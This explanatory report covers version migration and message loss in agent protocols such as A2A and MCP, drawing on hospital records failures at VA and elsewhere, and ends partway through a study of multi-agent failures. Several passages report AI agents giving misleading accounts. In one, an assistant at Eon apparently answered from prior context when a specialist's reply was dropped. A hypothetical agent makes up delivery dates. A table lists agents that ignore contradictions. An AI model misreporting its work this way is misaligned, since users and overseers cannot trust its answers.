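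If adoption rises at a steady rate from zero to 100 per cent, an average of one third of agent pairs will have mismatched versions over the whole migration. Delegation makes this worse. When a purchasing agent passes an order to a sales agent, which passes the delivery to a haulier's agent, all three need the same version. At the halfway point, the chance of that is 0.5³ + 0.5³, or 25 per cent, so three chains in four break.

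If a share *c* of the upgraded agents can also use the old version, the proportion of failing pairs falls to 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). When *c* is 80 per cent, the peak drops from 50 per cent to 10 per cent.

A2A should do even better if other libraries behave like the Python one. A call would then fail only when an old client calls an upgraded server with compatibility mode off. The probability of this is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of agents that have upgraded and *c* is the share of upgraded servers with the mode on. When half of agents have upgraded, this is 25 per cent if no upgraded server has the mode on and 5 per cent if four in five do.

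Real agents don't meet at random, so a popular supplier can do far more damage than these averages suggest. If it stops supporting version 0.3 when only 10% of its customers have upgraded, it cuts off the other 90% at once. Customers can upgrade their clients first without losing access, because the new client still works with old servers. Suppliers should keep compatibility mode on until their customers have upgraded.

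Some agents have no one available to upgrade them. MuleSoft offers a gateway that translates requests from clients on protocol version 1.0 for agents still on 0.3, so the old agents' code doesn't have to change.

### MCP puts the version in every request

MCP identifies each version by date. A date shows which of two versions is newer but not whether they are compatible, so software needs a list of the versions it supports.

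The 28 July 2026 edition of MCP changed how client and server agree on a protocol version. Under the November 2025 edition, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, a connection began with an `initialize` exchange, where client and server settled the version and listed their capabilities. A web server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request. Large services run many copies of a server, and a request failed if it reached a copy that did not recognise the session.

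The July edition is stateless at the protocol level, meaning the server can process each request without remembering earlier ones. Every request carries the protocol version and the client's name and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. This also helps with upgrades, because if an operator replaces the server between two requests, the new software checks the version on the next request instead of relying on a version agreed with the old software.

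If a server does not support the protocol version a client uses, it returns an error, and the client retries with a version both support. The Model Context Protocol documentation calls versions with the old opening exchange "legacy" and later ones "modern". Removing that exchange is itself a breaking change, because legacy clients still begin with it. During the transition, only "dual-era" software, which supports both legacy and modern versions, can work with all clients and servers.

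Agents can also negotiate a version that lacks a feature the task needs. In A2A 0.3, for example, a client using the JSON-RPC binding could not request a list of its tasks. A purchasing agent that lost its record of an order and fell back to 0.3 would have no standard way to find the order. The A2A specification therefore recommends that clients needing recent features request a specific version and avoid automatic fallback.

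### Matrix fixes the version for each room

A2A and MCP can mix versions because each message has one sender and one receiver, and software on either side can translate. Matrix can't rely on translation. Dougal's *Improving the security of the federation protocol* describes Matrix's aim as keeping a map of each room's state the same on all servers, without a central server and without the servers having to trust each other. The state includes who is a member, who is banned and who may join.

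A room's history splits into branches when servers change its state at the same moment or lose contact for a while. Each server merges the branches by running a state resolution algorithm. A 2018 proposal, *State Resolution*, describes the algorithm as effectively a pure function, so the same branches must always produce the same result. If one server ran an older algorithm, it could read every event correctly and still conclude that a banned user was a member.

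Matrix assigns each room a version at creation. The version sets the algorithm and event format that every participating server must follow. To change these rules, an administrator creates a replacement room with a newer version, and the members move there.

A shared algorithm can still produce the wrong result. In a state reset, a room returns to an earlier or incorrect state although nobody has revoked anything. The 2018 proposal traced some resets to servers that sent an event pointing to distant parts of the room's history, often innocently. Resets continued under version 2 of the algorithm. In *Yet another case of state reset in State Resolution v2*, a user reported that a room's joining rules and 51 membership records had reverted about two hours after the last change to the room's state. The user suspected that the first reset had caused the others but could not explain it.

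The Matrix maintainers addressed the problem again in 2025 with room version 12, which uses version 2.1 of the algorithm. *Project Hydra* (Dougal, 2025) reports that they warned of vulnerabilities on 16 July, scheduled the release of updated servers for 11 August and published the details on 14 August. Versions 2 and 2.1 both separate the state entries on which all branches agree from those in dispute, then check the disputed events against the room's permissions. Version 2 starts the first round of checks from the agreed entries. *State Res v2.1* explains that the new version starts it from an empty state, so an entry can't influence this round merely because every branch contains it.

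Updating a server does not repair its existing rooms. Each room keeps its old rules until an administrator replaces it. *Room Version 12* also changed room identifiers, which used to include a server name and are now a hash of the event that created the room. Any program that extracted the server name from the identifier, including some clients, had to change.

A2A mostly avoids this difficulty because only the remote agent keeps the record of a task. The difficulty would return if several agents each calculated a shared result. For example, three purchasing agents might use the same list of orders to calculate how much of the office budget remains. If one has a newer rule for cancelled orders, it may approve a purchase that the other two consider over budget, even though all three read the list correctly. Their owners should record the version of the rules in the list and start a new list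 when the rules change.

### Unused extension points stop working

Code that handles new versions and extensions may go unused for years, so nobody notices its bugs until the next change. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021), which the Internet Architecture Board published as RFC 9170, argues that a protocol remains able to change only if people regularly use its mechanisms for change.

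A TLS client used to offer the highest version it supported, and a server that supported only older versions was supposed to reply with the newest version it supported. New versions were rare, so many developers never tested this. When clients began to offer newer versions, some servers and network devices dropped the connection instead of choosing an older one. These failures were so common that the designers of TLS 1.3 abandoned the mechanism. A TLS 1.3 client puts the number for version 1.2 in the original version field and uses an extension to list the versions it supports.

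RFC 8701 (Benjamin, 2020) describes GREASE, a way to keep such mechanisms in use. It reserves a set of meaningless values, and clients mix a few of them at random into their real offers. A correct server ignores these values, while a faulty one fails at once, ideally while its developer is still testing it. Benjamin warns against changing the values' positions on every connection, because a faulty server might then fail only occasionally and an automatic retry would hide the bug. Keeping the positions fixed for a whole software release makes the failure repeatable.

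Dummy values don't guarantee that a receiver will accept real extensions, because a developer can write code that ignores only the reserved values. They also can't show that a receiver would process a real extension correctly, which is why RFC 9170 prefers genuine use where possible.

A2A's list of interfaces may already need this treatment. The new card lists several interfaces so that a supplier can later add one for version 2.0. But one migration example in *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* reads only the first entry, so a client built from it will fail when a supplier puts a newer interface first. Suppliers could expose the fault now by starting the list with a dummy entry with an invented binding, since a correct client will skip it.

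Clients could likewise add a dummy address to the extensions they request. Ordinary code should remove these values before they reach a language model, which may try to interpret them.

### A migration procedure

Agent Client Protocol's *Migrating from v1* says old agents and clients will probably remain common for some time and advises developers to support both versions side by side. A supplier moving its sales agent from A2A 0.3 to 1.0 could apply this advice as follows.

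1. **Advertise both versions.** Add an interface entry for each version to the Agent Card, and turn on compatibility mode at the same time. If the card has a digital signature, sign it again. Then ask customers to refresh any stored copies. Google's Gemini Enterprise, for example, keeps its own copy of the card from the day someone registers the agent.

2. **Negotiate on every request.** Clients should send the `A2A-Version` header each time, because a server must treat a missing header as 0.3. A new client that omits it may receive replies in the old format. If the server rejects a version, the client should retry only with one that supports everything the task needs, and it should log the version it used.

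3. **Run both versions on the same business logic.** Translate old and new messages into one internal form, so that the spending check exists only once. Reply in the version the client requested. The specification's migration appendix recommends sending only the current form, but an old parser could silently drop it. Test a complete order in each version, including streamed updates and notifications, and include a task that starts before the upgrade and finishes after it.

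4. **Measure the old traffic.** Count requests by version and by customer, with missing headers counted as 0.3. Watch for at least one full ordering cycle, since a customer that buys furniture once a quarter may send nothing for weeks. A low percentage can also hide an important customer, so look at who is still using the old version and what they use it for.

5. **Retire the old version in stages.** Announce a date and contact the customers that remain. Before that date, refuse 0.3 requests for an hour at an agreed time, with an error that lists the supported versions, and see who complains. Leave the old fields on the card until the end. Without them, an old client reports only that `url` is missing, and its owner may spend a day looking for a fault in the card instead of upgrading.

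## Make lost and unprocessed messages visible

An agent can lose customers' orders even if it supports every version they use. A message can reach the right organisation in a format its software reads correctly, then stop at a component that has nowhere to send it. Thousands of orders for medical care stopped this way at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and the doctors who signed them saw no sign of a problem.

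### Eleven thousand orders in an unwatched queue

VA runs hospitals for veterans. For decades its clinicians used VistA, a records system that VA had built itself. In 2018 VA signed a contract to replace it with a commercial system from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. Mann-Grandstaff in Spokane, Washington, was the first hospital to switch, on 24 October 2020.

The fullest account of what followed is *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), an investigation by the VA's inspector general. To order an X-ray or a follow-up appointment, a doctor chose a location from a drop-down menu. The menu listed every location at the hospital, but Cerner had linked each kind of order to only some of them. If the doctor chose an unlinked location, the system accepted the doctor's signature, showed the order as successfully entered, and then moved it to a holding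 list called the "unknown queue". The department that should have done the work received nothing, and hospital staff could not see the list. In response to the same mistake, VistA had warned the doctor and refused the signature.

Patients noticed first, and some asked why nobody had scheduled their scans. Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported the missing orders. The next day Cerner's support staff found more than 2,000 of them. By June 2021 over 11,000 orders had gone into the queue, 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services. A Cerner employee had to send the hospital a daily list, and staff cancelled and re-entered each order by hand.

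In June 2021 VA clinicians began to check whether the delays had hurt anyone. They assessed 1,286 orders and identified 149 harm events, classing 2 as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. The number of patients harmed may be lower, because some had several orders in the queue and one had 29. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist had ordered a four-week follow-up for a homeless patient with depression and a recent positive screen for suicide risk, but nobody scheduled it. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient called a crisis line with a plan for suicide and was hospitalized. In a case that VA classed as minor, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes saw the diabetes clinic 14 months late, by which time a doctor had also diagnosed kidney disease caused by the diabetes. The count of harm events is incomplete because VA did not assess every order, and the inspectors did not independently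 verify VA's data.

Cerner removed the unlinked locations from the menu in September 2021. The system did not start to warn doctors who chose one until February 2022, sixteen months after the switch. From March, hospital staff could list the queued orders themselves. In June the director of the records programme told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average, but that morning they had counted 522 across six hospitals.

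### What the department disputed

VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, accepted both of the inspectors' recommendations but disputed much of their account. He described the queue as a deliberate safety net for orders the system could not deliver, and blamed most unfilled orders on human error. The inspectors agreed that the software worked as its makers intended and removed the word "dysfunction" from their draft. They rejected his claim of human error because the system had offered doctors invalid choices and accepted them.

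The two sides also disagreed about who had known about the queue. Remy cited minutes from January 2020 and a workshop later that year as evidence that VA staff had discussed it before the switch. The VA leader who had supposedly approved the queue told the inspectors otherwise, as did that leader's supervisor, and programme officials could not produce the approval email. VA OIG concluded that Cerner had given VA no information it could act on.

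Remy wanted the 8,531 radiology orders left out of the total because they concerned walk-in patients, who need no appointment. The inspectors kept them because radiology staff had to follow up on each one. Remy attributed the remaining 2,512 to six weeks when staff did not manage the queue and Cerner did not remind them to.

The figures of 28 and 522 measured different things. In Remy's letter, 28 is the average for May at Spokane alone, which had only 5 orders in the queue on the day of the meeting. If both counts from that day are right, almost all of the 522 were at other hospitals. Spokane had already had problems with the queue and was watching it, so its figure was a poor guide to the rest. Neither count shows how old the orders were, which matters more than their number because an order left since April is more likely to be harmful than one from that morning.

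Remy's most useful point was that hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest strongly opposed removing the queue. Once they could see it, they found that it made patients safer. The inspectors replied that VA could keep the queue and still reduce its risks. VA OIG later closed two of its recommendations. It listed the one to evaluate the queue as implemented and the one to review Cerner's failure to inform VA as not implemented.

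This routing mismatch occurred inside one product, not between two makers' systems, although the programme also had a fault with medication identifiers between systems. The case still applies to agents because an agent that delegates work also chooses from a list of destinations, and it can choose one that looks valid but where the work is never handled. When different companies run the agents, no single supplier can look up where the work went.

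A message that nobody signs off can go undelivered, just like one with no route. In September 2023 Newcastle Hospitals, a hospital trust in north-east England, began reviewing 24,000 documents from the previous five years because staff might never have sent them to patients' family doctors. The BBC reported that letters awaiting a senior doctor's sign-off had gone into a folder few staff knew about. Family doctors have no reason to ask for letters they don't expect. The trust said the documents represented less than 0.3 per cent of its patient contacts, and some were internal papers that didn't need sending. But it started looking only after the regulator wrote to it.

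*Workforce and patient safety*, a 2025 report by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, found the same weakness more widely. Hospitals must issue a summary within 24 hours of discharging a patient, but they did not always check that staff had created, sent, received and acted on it.

### Who is responsible for a message

To prevent such losses, some system must be responsible for each message at every moment, and must either pass it on or report that it could not. Email has had this rule for decades. Under RFC 5321, the standard for sending mail between servers, the sending server keeps its copy until the receiver replies with the code 250. That reply makes the receiver responsible for delivering or relaying the message, and the receiver must not lose it because of a later crash. If delivery fails, the receiver must send a failure notice to the original sender.

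If the connection breaks before the 250 reply arrives, the sender has no confirmation that the receiver has the message, so it sends it again. This produces occasional duplicates, which email's designers preferred to lost messages. As a narrow exception, the standard lets servers silently discard mail that is almost certainly fraudulent, because a failure notice would often go to an innocent person whose address a spammer had forged.

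HL7 v2, the older hospital messaging standard, can acknowledge storage and processing separately. An accept acknowledgement confirms that the receiver has stored the message, so the sender does not need to resend it. An application acknowledgement confirms that the receiving application has processed the message, or gives the reason it could not. Suppose a ward orders a blood test under a code that the laboratory stopped using last year. The laboratory's interface stores the order and returns an accept acknowledgement. A minute later, the laboratory system cannot find the code and returns an application error. A ward that waits only for the first reply will believe the test is on its way.

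The sender can request each acknowledgement always, never, only after an error, or only after success. Requesting replies only after an error reduces traffic, but the sender then can't tell a lost message from a successful one.

XMPP, the instant-messaging standard, handles broken connections with an optional extension called stream management, in which each side counts the messages it has handled. If a phone loses its signal after sending twelve messages, it reconnects, identifies its old session and learns that the server handled only nine. It then resends the last three. If the server has already discarded the session, the phone must either resend unconfirmed messages and risk duplicates, or leave them unsent and risk losing them. The count covers only the link between the phone and its own server, so a separate extension is needed to confirm that a message reached the other person's phone.

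### Late delivery can also do harm

A system that keeps undelivered messages indefinitely can deliver them when they no longer make sense. On 7 November 2019, people across the United States received text messages that friends and relatives had sent on 14 February. Syniverse, a company that carries texts between mobile networks, said that one of its servers had failed in February and released 168,149 undelivered messages when staff reactivated it. Many recipients thought the texts were new, and some of the texts came from people who had since died.

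A person puzzled by a nine-month-old order for ten chairs can phone the sender, but a sales agent may ship the chairs even though the buyer has since found another supplier. RFC 5321 advises email servers to keep trying to deliver a message for at least four or five days, so an order sent on Monday for chairs needed by Friday could arrive after Friday.

*Offline Delivery and Reachability for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) proposes rules for A2A agents that are asleep when a message arrives. It is one person's draft and has no official standing. Under the proposal, a sleeping agent replies that it is asleep and states whether it has queued the message. It may say the message is queued only after storing it, and if its queue is full, it returns a different error. Every queued message has an expiry time, and the suggested default is seven days. On waking, the agent rechecks each message's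 signature and expiry and looks for duplicates. It must not make a payment, disclose a secret or take another irreversible step merely because a message has come out of the queue.

Even when the sleeping agent has safely stored a message, it returns HTTP status 503, which normally means that a service is unavailable. A purchasing agent that does not know Chapman's rules may treat the reply as a refusal and order the chairs elsewhere. The sales agent would then wake up and find a valid order less than seven days old.

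### What an A2A reply proves

A successful reply in A2A can mean several things, depending on what it contains:

| The client receives | What the client knows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A message without a task | The agent has answered | There is no task to look up later |
| A task in the submitted state | The agent has acknowledged the request | The agent may lose the task when it restarts |
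| A task in the working state | The agent reports that it has started | The work may stall, and a task has no field for a deadline |
| A task in the completed state | The agent reports success | The agent may have ignored part of the request or passed it to a service that lost it |
| A task in the failed or rejected state | The agent reports that it did not do the work | Part of the work may already have taken effect |

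The submitted state resembles HL7's accept acknowledgement but gives a weaker guarantee, because the A2A Protocol specification does not require the agent to store the task safely first. Ghumare warns that the default store in the Python library keeps tasks in memory, so a restart erases them. According to Quarkus, the Java library writes every event to its task store before sending it to clients. This protects clients as long as the store survives a restart. An Agent Card has no standard field for when or where an agent stores tasks, so a buyer has to ask the supplier.

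A client can also lose its own records. It can then use `ListTasks`, which JSON-RPC clients lacked in version 0.3, to retrieve the tasks it is allowed to see. The operation returns up to 100 tasks at a time, along with the total number, and the client can filter them by conversation, state or time of last update.

`ListTasks` is less helpful if the connection broke before the first reply, because the client never received the task's identifier. The client can look for a recent order of ten chairs, but the specification does not guarantee that a task's history includes the message that started it. If the company ordered ten chairs twice that week, the two tasks may look identical. A shared profile for office orders should therefore require the supplier to copy the buyer's order number into the task's metadata.

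For long jobs, a client usually gives the agent a webhook, a web address where the agent can send notifications. A2A requires the agent to attempt each delivery at least once, but retries are optional, and the agent may stop after repeated failures. This is a weaker guarantee than what engineers call "at-least-once delivery", in which the sender keeps trying until the receiver confirms. If the client's server is restarting during the only attempt, the client never receives the notification.

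The agent may also send the same notification twice if the buyer's confirmation gets lost. A second "completed" for the same task is harmless if the buyer's software only records the state. A repeated piece of a result is more dangerous, because A2A lets an agent send a long document in parts, each with an instruction to append it to the earlier parts. The events that carry these parts have no sequence number, so a simple receiver would add the same page of an invoice twice.

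*Event and Webhook Delivery Semantics* (Panke, 2026) describes the same problem across the internet, where services share no contract for webhooks and so differ on retries, acknowledgements and identifiers. A2A libraries vary in the same way. *car-a2a 0.6.0* sends each notification only once and logs any failure. *turul-a2a 0.1.9* stores the client's address but delivers nothing unless the developer connects a separate delivery component. Without that component, a client could register successfully and never receive a notification. Ghumare adds that a server which keeps registrations only in memory will lose them if its operator installs an update while a task is running.

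When a client receives a notification, it should therefore fetch the task and use the state and results it finds there. It should also check unfinished tasks at regular intervals, in case no notification comes.

### When the model never sees the error

An error message can also be lost after it arrives. At Eon, the data company whose assistant passes questions to specialist agents, a specialist that failed often returned an event with an error message but no content. The agent framework could easily drop such an event while assembling the text for the coordinating model. The model then received neither an answer nor an error, and according to Schifter it answered "from whatever it already had".

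The user had no way to tell this answer from a real one. Eon's software now turns every error event into text that the model can read. With the first version of this fix, the model kept citing a single server error in later turns instead of asking the specialist again, so the developers had to instruct it to retry each time. It would be safer to have ordinary code confirm that every delegated question has either an answer or a recorded failure before the user sees a reply.

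Schifter reports two other failures. In one, the client held a single request open until the specialist had finished, but a gateway between them cut off every request after sixty seconds. Jobs longer than that worked on an engineer's own machine but failed in production. Each retry failed too, until the assistant ran out of turns and the user received nothing. Eon switched to streaming, where regular progress events keep the connection alive.

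In the other, conversations began to fail after about twenty minutes because the specialist stored the conversation's history, which eventually exceeded the amount of text its model could read. A2A has no standard way for a specialist to request a fresh conversation, so Eon now starts one by changing a counter in the conversation's identifier.

Handoffs often cause trouble even when all the agents run in one framework. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) gathered 22,848 closed issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, from 21 projects in November 2025. A language model and then a human reviewer narrowed these to 944 about multi-agent systems. Of those, 62 described failures to coordinate or hand over work, and 40 described agents running in the wrong order or not at all, including a sequence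 that stopped after the first agent. Another 30 concerned wrongly assigned roles, and only 12 badly formed messages. The researchers also recorded routing faults, including a managing model that did not seem to delegate queries to other agents.

In these figures, handoff failures outnumbered badly formed messages by about five to one, so validating the format of every message would leave most of the reported problems unsolved. The counts do not measure how often handoffs fail, and they probably understate silent losses, since people report only the faults they notice.

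### Small losses add up

Suppose a large company's purchasing agent sends 10,000 orders in a month. Each order passes to a sales agent, a warehouse's agent and then a haulier's agent, and a confirmation returns by the same route, making six hops in all. If each hop silently loses a share *p* of messages, the share of orders that go wrong over *n* hops is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5 per cent and *n* is six, that is 1 − 0.995⁶, or 2.96 per cent.

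| Hop | Messages that arrive | Lost on this hop |
|---|---|---|
| Order reaches the sales agent | 9,950 | 50 |
| Order reaches the warehouse's agent | 9,900 | 50 |
| Order reaches the haulier's agent | 9,851 | 49 |
| Confirmation reaches the warehouse's agent | 9,801 | 50 |
| Confirmation reaches the sales agent | 9,752 | 49 |
| Confirmation reaches the purchasing agent | 9,704 | 48 |

Every operator sees 99.5 per cent of messages arrive and may reasonably think its link is working well. But the buyer is missing 296 confirmations. In 149 of these cases the haulier never received the order, so the customer gets no chairs. In the other 147 the haulier has the order and will deliver, but the buyer has no record of this. The loss rate is invented, and the calculation assumes losses are random and independent.

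**Deadlines.** The purchasing agent's software should give each order a deadline, such as the end of the next working day, for reaching a final state. All 296 orders then appear on a list of overdue work. Ordinary code should do the timing, because a model that receives nothing may not detect that a message is missing. Each order should also carry an expiry time, so that the sales agent refuses it if it arrives nine months later. A missed deadline does not show which of the two groups an order belongs to.

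**Idempotent retries.** An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. If ordering is idempotent, the buyer can resend an overdue order without knowing whether the first copy arrived. Retrying all 296 overdue orders once would leave about 9 unresolved if losses are random. But every agent on the route must recognise a repeated order number, pass on any unfinished order under the same number and return the stored result for a finished one. If the agents didn't check for repeats, about 145 of the 147 orders that had already reached the haulier would reach it again, and those customers would receive a second set of chairs.

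Clix's documentation describes a working version for A2A. If a client repeats a request with the same key, Clix returns the stored response. It uses the `messageId` as the key if the client supplies no other. A language model can defeat this protection if, when asked to "try again", it rewords the order and gives it a new identifier, because the supplier then sees a new order. The code that handles retries should resend the original message unchanged.

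**A queue with a named owner.** Some orders will fail on every attempt, as Eon's long requests did at the gateway. After a fixed number of retries, the software should move the order to a queue for undeliverable messages, notify the sender at once and record the reason. A named person should be responsible for the queue. VA eventually assigned one staff member and two substitutes to this job at each of its newer sites. The alarm should depend on the age of the oldest order rather than the number of orders, since one forgotten order may matter more than fifty from that morning. The owner can test the arrangement by placing a dummy order in the queue and timing the response.

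The owner also needs the authority to get causes fixed. Staff at Spokane spent an estimated 165 hours monitoring and managing the queue in the six months to May 2022, after Cerner had removed the unlinked locations.

**Daily reconciliation.** Each day, neighbouring agents on the route should compare what one sent with what the other received. Every order the purchasing agent sent yesterday should be completed, refused, failed, still within its deadline or in the queue. An order in none of these states is missing, and it was lost at the first hop where the two agents' records differ. The companies need to share only order numbers and states, so the supplier's agent can keep its workings private.

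The comparison should use order numbers as well as totals, because one lost order and one duplicate leave the total unchanged. The buyer can collect the supplier's records with `ListTasks`, and should do so daily because A2A allows agents to delete finished tasks.

Reconciliation can reveal missing messages even if nobody knows where they are going. At Spokane, a daily comparison of the orders doctors had signed with those each department had received would have exposed the gap within a day, before anyone had heard of the unknown queue. It would not have caught an order that arrived with the wrong contents. For example, if an order for ten chairs loses its price ceiling, its number and state still match in both records.

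## Check that both sides give a message the same meaning

Reconciliation also misses messages that arrive complete but refer to the wrong thing. For almost two and a half years, VA's new records system, which also left orders in the unknown queue, sent a shared database the wrong codes for some patients' medicines. Hospitals across the country used those codes to warn doctors about dangerous combinations.

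### Two medicines with one code

VA gives each medicine an identifying number. VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) describes how VA's new and old record systems shared these numbers. When a doctor at one of the five sites with the new system prescribed a medicine, the system sent the medicine's number to the Health Data Repository, a database that all VA hospitals share. Another 166 medical centres still used VistA, the old system. If a doctor at one of them later prescribed something for the same patient, VistA fetched the earlier numbers from the repository and checked the new medicine for interactions, duplicates and allergies.

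VA's mail-order pharmacy handles about 80 per cent of outpatient prescriptions. When it processed prescriptions together, an error in Cerner's code could give different medicines the same number in the data sent to the repository. Patients still received the right medicines and the new system's own records were correct, but VistA's automatic check relied on the repository's copy, which was wrong. A format check would not have caught the error, because each number was a genuine VA number in the right field.

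Suppose a patient takes vitamin D and the blood thinner warfarin, but the repository lists vitamin D's number for both. A doctor at a VistA hospital then prescribes aspirin, which can cause serious bleeding in someone on warfarin. The check compares aspirin only with vitamin D, finds no conflict and displays no warning. Most prescriptions produce no warning, so the doctor has no reason to suspect a mistake.

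A wrong number can also trigger a needless warning, which is how VA found the fault. On 31 March 2023 a doctor at a VistA site prescribed a medicine and received an alert that it interacted with one from a new site. Staff knew that the two did not interact and reported the alert. Specialists found the duplicated numbers the same day, and Oracle, by then Cerner's owner, corrected the code on 7 April. The fault had existed since October 2020, when the first hospital switched.

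### What the figures of 120,000 and 250,000 count

The correction applied only to new data. In December 2023 the repository still held wrong numbers for the active prescriptions of about 120,000 patients. About 67,000 of them had also received prescriptions at VistA sites, and VA did not know whether any had been harmed. VA's pharmacy council had withdrawn its request for Oracle to resend the data, because VA prescriptions last at most a year and the wrong records would expire by April 2024.

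While investigating the mail-order error, VA found other problems. Medicines that a doctor had stopped still appeared as current in VistA, and allergy warnings were missing or appeared for the wrong medicine. Part of the cause was that the document defining the interface covered dispensing a medicine but not later events, such as a doctor stopping it. Both systems could follow the document exactly and still leave VistA with an outdated list.

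VA could not tell which patients these further errors had affected, so it counted everyone they might have affected. About 190,000 people had a prescription from a new site and 126,000 had an allergy on record there. Some 68,000 were in both groups, so the total was 248,000, or roughly 250,000. These people were exposed to a possible error, but far fewer may have a wrong record. In its conclusion, VA OIG describes all 250,000 as patients who had received care at a VistA site, but the count did not require this. Case (2024) was more careful in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, telling Congress that these patients could be at risk if they went to a VistA site.

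One patient's case shows the possible harm. A veteran whose adrenal glands produced too little cortisol needed prednisone every day for life. In spring 2023 the veteran entered a residential programme at a VistA site, where staff could not see the latest prednisone prescription in VistA and assumed the treatment had ended months earlier. On the fifth day the veteran felt faint, had trouble concentrating, and found the current prescription on a mobile phone. An emergency room supplied the medicine. At admission the same records had also led VistA to give a false interaction warning about another medicine, which the nurse practitioner overrode.

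Testing had missed all of this. VA's programme office wrote a test plan that covered data transfer from the new system to the repository, and Oracle followed it. According to Case, nobody verified the data that VistA users received. A tester could have found at least some errors by sending two prescriptions through the mail-order pharmacy and then opening the patient's record at a VistA hospital, and agents need this kind of end-to-end test too.

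Until the bad records expired, VA asked doctors at VistA sites to check medicines by hand for patients from the new sites, though some veterans take more than twenty. VA had no process for confirming that doctors did the checks. Between November 2024 and August 2025, VA OIG closed all nine of its recommendations as implemented.

### Defining a message by what its sender believes

The VA error was about what a code refers to. The early agent languages KQML and FIPA ACL left such vocabulary to a separate dictionary, called an ontology, and mainly defined the act each message performs, such as informing or asking.

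FIPA ACL defined each act by the sender's beliefs and intentions, and KQML's developers added similar definitions to their language. For agent *i* to inform agent *j* of a statement *p*, FIPA required that

B*ᵢ p* ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ p* ∨ Uif*ⱼ p*)

B*ᵢ p* means that *i* believes *p*. Bif*ⱼ p* means that *j* already believes either *p* or its opposite, and Uif*ⱼ p* means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. So the sender must believe the statement and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The purpose of the act is for the receiver to believe it too (B*ⱼ p*).

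Suppose the furniture supplier's agent informs the buyer that ten chairs will arrive by Friday. Under this definition, the agent has followed the standard only if it believes they will. Michael Wooldridge objected in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998) that a standard is of little use unless someone can test whether a program complies with it. Nobody could test compliance with this one, because nobody knew how to read beliefs from an arbitrary program. A supplier whose agent made up delivery dates could claim to comply, and a buyer could not prove otherwise.

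Munindar Singh made a similar objection the same year in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* and proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. The supplier's message would then commit the supplier to deliver ten chairs by Friday, and anyone with the message and the delivery note could check whether the supplier had delivered them on time.

The languages also depended on handmade ontologies, which were hard to maintain and too rigid for changing environments, according to *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols. Language models remove much of that rigidity because they can interpret words that no ontology defines, but Wooldridge's objection still applies. A buyer can ask the supplier's model whether it really believes the chairs will arrive, but cannot verify the reply either. Singh's remedy works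 equally well for language models because it depends only on records that both companies can inspect.

### What A2A leaves undefined

A2A doesn't define messages in terms of beliefs or commitments. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists every field in version 1.0. Each skill on an Agent Card must have an identifier, a name, a description and some tags. It may also have example prompts and a list of accepted content types, such as plain text or JSON. The Agentic AI Foundation publishes a sample card whose only skill is described as "Say hi."

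A supplier could describe a skill only as "Order furniture". A buyer's model can parse the words, but they don't specify whether the agent places a binding order or prepares a quotation, whether prices include tax, or whether "10" means ten chairs or ten boxes of two. A2A has no standard field for any of these. A supplier can explain them in the description, and a model may interpret it correctly, but ordinary code cannot check an order against free text.

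The meaning of "completed" is just as ambiguous. Google Cloud defines a "completed" task as one that has "finished successfully", and the agent that did the work decides what counts as success. The sales agent could report completion when it has booked the order, when the chairs leave the warehouse, or when they reach the office. If it reports completion at booking and the buyer's software treats that as delivery, the software may stop tracking chairs that are still in the warehouse.

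In the new system at VA's hospital in Columbus, Ohio, the screen where nurses reviewed a patient's medicines had a button labelled "complete". Nurses pressed it to record that they had finished the review. According to VA OIG, the button instead marked the medicine as finished and made the order inactive, without notifying the doctor. Nurses cancelled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients this way before anyone noticed. Both meanings of "complete" were reasonable, and no error occurred that a log could record.

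Yuan and colleagues find this kind of gap across agent protocols. They rated each protocol's support for clarifying requests, maintaining shared context and verifying results, and found little or no support for any of the three in MCP. They gave A2A full marks for clarification and context and partial marks for verification, but elsewhere in the survey they write that A2A doesn't specify how agents should settle an ambiguous request. Both judgements have some basis, since A2A lets an agent pause to ask a question but doesn't require it to. The ratings are based on specifications and don't measure how agents behave.

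### What agents did in 2,500 recorded runs

If the protocol does not verify meaning, the agents might do it themselves. The largest test of this so far is *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at Salesforce and four universities. They recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents with different principals had to complete a task that none could complete alone. Each agent worked in an isolated container with its own documents, tools and credentials, and could reach the others only by message.

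The runs covered 488 scenarios. In 374, the agents shared a goal, for example when several specialists prepared a legal document. Another 56 combined shared work with conflicting incentives, and the other 58 were commercial contests such as auctions and contract negotiations. Each agent ran in a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude Code ran Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Codex ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra, and Cursor ran Grok 4.6. The researchers assessed what actually happened in each container, whether the final work was correct, and how each agent treated its own principal.

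They sorted what went wrong into 20 failure modes:

| Area | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Finding and delegating (5) | Never contacts an agent that holds needed material; contacts one only if the task's wording names what it holds; wrongly concludes that it lacks an ability; delegates work but does not use the answer; drops or changes a limit when passing work on |
| Shared facts and records (5) | Asks another agent to analyse the asker's own material; submits the work before a reply arrives; reports a document as missing when an uncontacted agent has it; submits a record that conflicts with the other party's; leaves an action that nobody can trace to its original authorisation |
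| Verification (4) | Never re-checks another agent's claim; treats a report of evidence as the evidence; notices a contradiction but acts as if it had not; holds all the facts of a contradiction but never draws the conclusion |
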